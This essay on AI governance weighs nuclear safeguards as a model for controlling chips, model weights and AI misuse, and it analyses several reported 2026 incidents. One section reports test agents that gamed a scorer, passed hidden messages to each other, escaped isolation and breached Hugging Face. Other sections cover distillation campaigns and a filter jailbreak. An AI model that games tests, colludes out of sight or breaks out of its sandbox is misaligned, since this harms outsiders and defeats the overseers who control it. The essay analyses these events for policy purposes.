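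In their summary, Hendrycks and colleagues compare only the control of chips to the control of fissile material. The separation between weights and misuse does not come from the nuclear regimes and doesn't seem to need them. DNA screening is a better precedent for preventing misuse than anything in the nuclear field. A company that makes DNA to order has mostly legitimate customers, sees each order before filling it, and can refuse. Screening is easier for it than for an AI company, because software can compare a DNA sequence with a list of known pathogens, whereas a customer can reword a request to a chatbot indefinitely.

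All three controls are meant to keep AI from rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on deterrence to restrain a rival great power. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical damage to data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

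The strategy therefore relies on spies and saboteurs instead of the inspectors used in nuclear safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues also want some transparency into data centres, but sabotage and transparency could obstruct each other. A government that expects sabotage has a good reason to keep the location of its chips secret from foreigners, as Iran does with its uranium.

### What inspectors could count

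Inspectors can't keep accounts of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Sastry and colleagues (2024) propose controlling the chips instead. According to Hatz's summary, they argue that advanced chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them in ways they can't control data or algorithms.

Baker (2023) reached a similar conclusion after studying where nuclear arms control verification had succeeded and failed. According to Hatz, Baker thinks verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, but governments would have to focus on things they can verify, such as chips, and develop the technical methods and institutions in advance.

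Counting the chips would be fairly easy. They are separate items, like cans of plutonium, so inspectors would not face the measurement errors that make a reprocessing plant so hard to inspect. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 3,000 of them to another site. If inspectors look for 100 chips chosen at random from the company's list, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The company could claim to have scrapped the missing chips. Hendrycks and colleagues list verifying scrapped chips among the problems that technology alone will not solve.

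A chip is equipment, so it is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb without leaving the building. Similarly, the same chips can train a translation tool one month and a model that designs pathogens the next, and an inventory of the chips would be the same in both cases. Inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed, and those records might reveal a company's most valuable techniques or a government's military work.

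Two works in Hatz's review are relevant to this problem. Ding (2024) studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing complex technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Hickey (2024) drew on the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and argued that inspectors would need technical ways to distinguish permitted AI systems from restricted ones. Missiles can be distinguished by length and range, but it's not clear what an inspector could measure on a running chip to tell one kind of training from another.

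Undeclared chips would be even harder to detect. IAEA inspectors can find traces of secret enrichment by wiping a wall with a cloth, but chips are not radioactive and leave no such particles. OpenAI suggested tracking energy use. If each chip and its cooling need about 1.4 kilowatts, a hidden site with 3,000 chips would use roughly 4 megawatts, about as much as a large hospital. Tracking energy use might well expose a giant data centre, but a 4-megawatt site could be mistaken for a factory.

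### Looking for a significant quantity

The IAEA can plan its inspections around eight kilograms of plutonium because a bomb needs a certain amount of material. A state with only two kilograms does not have enough, however long it waits.

Computing does not work like this. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations to train, the figure above which the EU presumes that a model is one of the most advanced. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training takes

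10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chip-days,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A developer could use 2,900 chips for 100 days or 800 chips for a year. Half as many chips take twice as long, but they still finish the job. Inspectors could ignore somebody with ten chips, who would need about 80 years, but there is no clear point at which a collection of chips becomes large enough to matter.

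The time needed for training also depends on the number of chips. The IAEA can set a single one-month detection goal for separated plutonium because every state would need roughly the same time to turn it into bomb parts. But the owner of 100,000 chips could finish the training in less than three days, long before a monthly visit. Inspectors would have to monitor the largest data centres continuously, as they do the largest reprocessing plants.

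Any threshold would also go out of date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, reaching the same performance would take far fewer chips within a few years.

| Time from now | Operations needed | Chips needed to train it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
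| 2 years | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 4 years | 1.6 × 10²³ | 45 |

After four years, inspectors would be looking for a few shelves of equipment. The rate may slow, but chips are also getting faster, which would reduce the amount of equipment further. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has no comparable trend.

A compute threshold is still useful for choosing which developers to inspect, roughly as the EU does, but it cannot define how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect. Counting copies of the weights does not help either. One copy contains the whole model, so the nearest equivalent to a significant quantity is a single file.

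### When anyone can download the weights

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison between computing and uranium has limits. According to Hatz, one limit is that releasing trained weights spreads capability in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Anyone who obtains published weights has the finished product and needs only enough hardware to run it, whereas someone with a published bomb design would still need to obtain plutonium.

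Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Suppose the model that took 2,900 chips to train can run on eight. Before its release, inspectors could concentrate on the few organisations with thousands of chips. Afterwards, even a complete register of large data centres would not restore control of the model. To know who could use it, inspectors would have to track every group of eight chips in the world, including those in university laboratories and small companies.

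After a model's weights are released, tracking chips would still show who could run it on a large scale. Chip inspection does little against someone who wants advice on making one pathogen, because they need only one copy of the model and can run it slowly. It remains useful, though weaker, against someone who wants thousands of automated hackers working at once, because that takes a lot of hardware.

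Published weights pose the same problem for inspectors whether the developer or a thief released them. Chip inspection therefore depends on good weight security, even though its purpose is to check the owner. The owner would also have to commit to not releasing dangerous weights, because otherwise it could publish them without breaking its commitments.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call AI policy based on the nuclear comparison "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology. They prefer practical rules for each sector that uses AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also object that AI is too general for the comparison, as Hatz reports, and add that much of the research happens outside governments. Participants at a discussion described by the Federation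 of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) likewise noted that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies drive AI.

The generality of AI is a serious obstacle to inspecting what chips do, because nearly all of their work is harmless and much of it is confidential. Generality is a weaker objection to a standard for protecting model weights. A medical regulator can judge whether an AI system reads X-rays accurately, but it has little reason to ask who can copy the underlying model. The same model may also serve banks and schools, so no single sector's regulator would be the obvious choice to protect it.

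Private companies run many nuclear plants, so private ownership of AI is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it may seem. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which then require their companies to keep accounts of nuclear material and admit inspectors. An AI treaty could work the same way, but only if governments were willing to regulate their own developers. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider such regulation harder and more urgent than international frameworks and would put it first.

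An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, argues that the nuclear record is less impressive than people think. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today only nine do, but the essay gives international institutions limited credit for this. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under intense American pressure, while Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and built it.

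The essay also claims that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's programme. That is doubtful, because Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment programme ten years later.

This history is a good reason not to expect inspectors to stop a determined government. It is a weaker argument against using them to find out what a government is doing, since the United States could pressure Taiwan only because it knew about the programme. Intelligence agencies can also provide this information, but other countries may not believe them.

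The essay's other main objection is that AI has not yet caused a disaster that would create lasting public pressure for oversight, whereas atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before governments began to negotiate over nuclear weapons. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. This seems the most damaging objection to an AI version of safeguards, because it would remain even if every government agreed to let inspectors in.

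### What the comparison is still good for

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are not very similar. In the works she reviewed, nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It also provides warnings about what will not work, often drawn from the differences between the two technologies. And it makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed putting nuclear energy under international control.

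The attempt to find an AI equivalent of the significant quantity is an example of the second use. It fails, but it shows that an AI inspectorate would have to work without one. Hatz's reply helps less when someone wants to copy part of a nuclear institution, because that part must also work for AI. She also reports that authors in this field warn against reading too much into a single historical case, since nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone without the IAEA.

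Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. No group is about the division of nuclear governance into physical protection, safeguards and safety.

Some works in the last group suggest dividing up the checks on AI companies. Hatz cites Stein and colleagues (2024) among those who would have private auditors review a company's governance and security under public oversight, while a public body took part directly in testing the model's most dangerous capabilities. Theft and misuse would then have different inspectors. Assigning security to private auditors is odd, because governments know more than they do about the foreign spies who might steal the weights.

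*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) describes a nuclear concept that suggests combining the standards. The US Defense Department uses "surety" to mean that its nuclear weapons "are safe, secure, and under positive control", which covers accidents, theft and unauthorised use together. This makes sense for weapons that a single owner guards and hopes never to use. The article contrasts them with commercial AI models, which companies want to distribute quickly and widely. Surety might suit a model that a company has trained but not yet released, when only its own staff can misuse it or steal it from the inside. Once the company has millions of customers, it has to let strangers use the model while keeping them away from the weights.

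## AI incidents that fit neither standard

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secure, outsiders can copy much of what the model can do. They usually do this through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. AI companies also use distillation legitimately, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

### Copying a model through its answers

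In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude against its terms of service. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

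Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a later, larger case. In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba's AI team had held 28.8 million conversations with Claude through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 conversations per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match, so a limit on each account would have caught very little.

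A limit on outgoing data would not have helped either. If the average answer is 4 kilobytes, 28.8 million answers come to about 115 gigabytes, or 30 kilobytes a second over the 45 days. That is 0.03 per cent of the traffic of a service that sends out 100 megabytes a second.

Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their pattern. A single request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Some accounts shared payment methods or sent synchronised requests. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

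These are one competitor's accusations against others. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese progress depends on American models. The counts measure how much the developers collected but not how much their models improved as a result. Still, the problem seems to be continuing. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News, reports 151 million exchanges for a single Alibaba operation.

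RAND treats distillation as a threat to the weights, which makes sense because it produces a private model without the original developer's filters. But the staff who can detect it monitor customer accounts, and they would normally work under the use standard. If that standard required them to look only for dangerous requests, they would let every message used for distillation through. Separate standards would help here only if one of them explicitly included distillation. One sensible arrangement would have account monitors look for it and weight security staff decide how much copying the company can tolerate.

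Distillation resembles the diversion of plutonium in small amounts, where each removal looks like normal operation and only the total is alarming. But a state has to declare its plutonium, while a customer doesn't have to tell anyone what it does with a model's answers. There is also no known number of answers that would count as a significant quantity. Most of the accounts in Anthropic's cases were fraudulent, so the people behind them were more like a front company that buys centrifuge parts for a customer who could not get an export licence than a lawful holder who later broke a promise. Suppliers can respond to front companies by sharing information about suspicious buyers, and Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

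### An attack with no thief and no customer

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it discovered a break-in to its systems and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, had broken in while OpenAI was testing them.

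OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, one of them a research prototype that it never intended to release. It ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and switched off its usual filters because they would have hidden what the models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They left messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software, reached the internet through it, and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

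OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after noting in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

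Neither account mentions any theft of weights, and no customer took part. A use standard that starts when a model goes on sale would have required nothing of OpenAI. OpenAI's production filters would have flagged the agents' work, but filters that block hacking would also have blocked a test of hacking. The breach weakens the argument that a company can wait to finish its filters because a model in training has no customers to misuse it.

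OpenAI staff had already seen warning signs. In late May a team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service broke down, they discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

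Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. The decision of 27 June resembles the mistake at Y-12, where officers took intruders for maintenance workers, because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test can easily look like an agent doing its job.

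The agents were in some ways like dishonest employees, since OpenAI had put them inside its systems and given them working credentials. But nuclear defences against such employees rely on people differing from one another. Under a two-person rule, a thief needs an accomplice, and most colleagues would refuse. Of the agents on the message board, about 58 per cent joined the attack. If each had needed approval from another agent picked at random from that group, about a third of the pairs (0.58²) would have been two attackers. These agents were an unusual subset of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but two copies of one model are still more likely to share a fault than two employees are.

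A nuclear accident is probably the closer comparison, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack and it began with a faulty set of tasks. Like OpenAI, Chernobyl's operators were running a test with some protective systems switched off. At OpenAI, a single software service gave the agents a way to exchange messages and a way out, so one weak point undermined several protections, as the flood did at Fukushima. The comparison fails once somebody repairs the first fault because, unlike floodwater, agents can look for another gap. A safety case for such a test would have to assume that they will, as a design basis threat does for human attackers.

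OpenAI did use weight security in its response to the incident. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used the prototype and related models, and locked down their weights, because an agent cannot run without its model's weights. It has since added separate layers of network isolation and is building a tool to stop tests quickly.

The outside investigation, like the IAEA's protection missions, depended on an invitation and had similar limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove any non-public information from their report. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about the report. The Decoder reports that METR now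 wants companies to keep logs of such incidents and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

### Publishing the weights

OpenAI could lock away its prototype because it controlled the copies. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that control. A weight security standard forbids unauthorised release, but the developer has authorised this one. A use standard depends mostly on a service that the developer runs, and people who download the model can run it without that service. The developer can forbid harmful uses in a licence, but it will rarely know who is breaking the terms. So neither standard would cover the decision to publish the weights or what happens to the model afterwards.

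There are good arguments for publishing a model. Outside researchers can study the model itself instead of just its answers. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. Small firms become less dependent on a few suppliers. Also, nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model.

Supporters also argue that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds much to what people can already do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) provides some evidence for this. After outside researchers got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit a software flaw, Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which usually publishes its models' weights. Withholding Fable 5 would have done little to keep that demonstration from anyone.

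The main argument against publishing a model is that it can't be undone. Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported trick in less than three weeks and applied it to all users of the service. The developer of a published model could release a corrected version, but a criminal would keep the old one. Like thieves who steal a model, users of a published one also escape the developer's filters and can remove the refusals.

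Comparing a new model with existing ones becomes less reassuring when developers do it repeatedly. If each newly published model is 5 per cent more capable than the last, every release looks minor, but fifteen of them roughly double the capability (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). A regulator would do better with a fixed test, such as whether the model can help an amateur make a pathogen. The developer should run that test on a version with the refusals removed, since some users will remove them. Publication is probably reasonable for most models, but it is hard to justify for one that would need strong filters if the same company offered it online.

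Anthropic warns that distillation becomes more dangerous if distillers publish their models, because a guarded model's capabilities could then become publicly available without anyone having taken its weights.

Nuclear governance has no close equivalent to the publication of model weights. Under the standard safeguards agreement, inspection can end once material has been used up or diluted so far that it no longer matters for weapons. Publishing a model's weights ends control over them without making the model any less capable.

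### An export order against an online service

In June 2026 the US government used a law designed for controlling transfers to restrict an online service. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong filters, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations with fewer filters. On 12 June the company received the order in a letter from the Commerce Department. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported it the next day.

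The letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

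The letter gave no details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters and that the government had learned of their report.

On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives the same dates for the order and its withdrawal. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about foreign users. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique more than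 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It then reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide, so nationality evidently no longer decided who could use it.

Somebody had got past a filter on a deployed model, which is a problem for a use standard. The government responded by controlling transfers, which is closer to the purpose of a weight security standard. This remedy fit the problem poorly, because an American criminal could have used the same trick and a Canadian programmer who had done nothing wrong lost access. Under a use standard, the government could have set Anthropic a deadline to fix the filter or suspended only the model's help with hacking.

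The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

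The government had reason to act quickly. Fable 5 was three days old, and officials could not be sure that the trick was minor. If it had unlocked the model's full hacking skills, waiting for a careful review could have led to harm. Most of the evidence that it was minor comes from Anthropic, though the company says that government researchers tested the filters and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a fair and transparent legal process for doing so.

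Anthropic's customers are like households that buy electricity from a nuclear plant. Governments license exports of nuclear fuel and reactors, but selling a reactor's electricity across a border does not require a nuclear export licence. If the reactor has a fault, the safety regulator can shut it down, say what is wrong and set conditions for restarting it. The June order had much the same effect as a shutdown, but an export office issued it and did not tell the operator what to repair.

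### What an interface rule would have to cover

American nuclear operators have to check changes for their effects on both safety and security, under 10 CFR 73.58. An AI version would need to include events as well as planned changes, because distillation and jailbreaks start outside the company. It might begin with a list like this:

| Change or event | Duty |
|---|---|
| A test with filters off, or new tools for agents | Security staff approve the isolation on the assumption that agents will try to escape |
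| Similar requests from many accounts | Account monitors alert weight security staff, who judge how much capability is leaving |
| A plan to publish weights | Staff test the model without its refusals, and somebody outside the product team approves the release |
| A serious way round the filters | The company fixes it by a deadline and warns other developers |
| A suspected theft of weights | Security staff alert the people who maintain the filters |
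| New storage of customers' conversations | Security staff check how well the company can guard them |

The last two rows concern less obvious conflicts. Someone who steals a copy of a model can practise on it unobserved and may find tricks that also work on the public service. Storing conversations helps a company detect misuse, which is why Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, but it also gives intruders more to steal.

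Somebody must also have the authority to stop a test or a service. At OpenAI, the staff on call on 27 June knew which test had caused the alarm but let it run. The rule could require an automatic stop whenever an agent reaches a forbidden system, and allow a restart only after security staff and the people running the test both agree. This would interrupt some harmless work, but it would have done much less harm than the breach did.

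Companies and governments also need a common way to rate the severity of incidents. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have been useful in June, but distillation would score close to zero because each answer is harmless, and the Hugging Face breach involved no jailbreak. To cover these incidents, the scale would also have to measure how much capability has left the company's control and what harm a model has already done to outsiders.

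The rule should specify in advance who is told what. Other developers need a warning about a new jailbreak, but they may not need the exact wording. The victim of an escaped agent needs the full details at once. Hugging Face had to investigate its break-in for several days without OpenAI's help, because OpenAI did not connect the two incidents until 20 July. After a serious incident, outside investigators should be able to set their own scope and give a regulator an unredacted report, even if the public version omits details that would help attackers.

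Governments would also need limits on their power to suspend a service. When they order a suspension, they should identify the fault, restrict no more than the fault requires and tell the company what it must do to have the order lifted. Export controls could then go back to covering transfers of model weights, which they suit much better.

No list will cover every incident, so the rule needs a default. One named executive should be responsible for any incident that neither team claims, until one of the teams formally takes it over.
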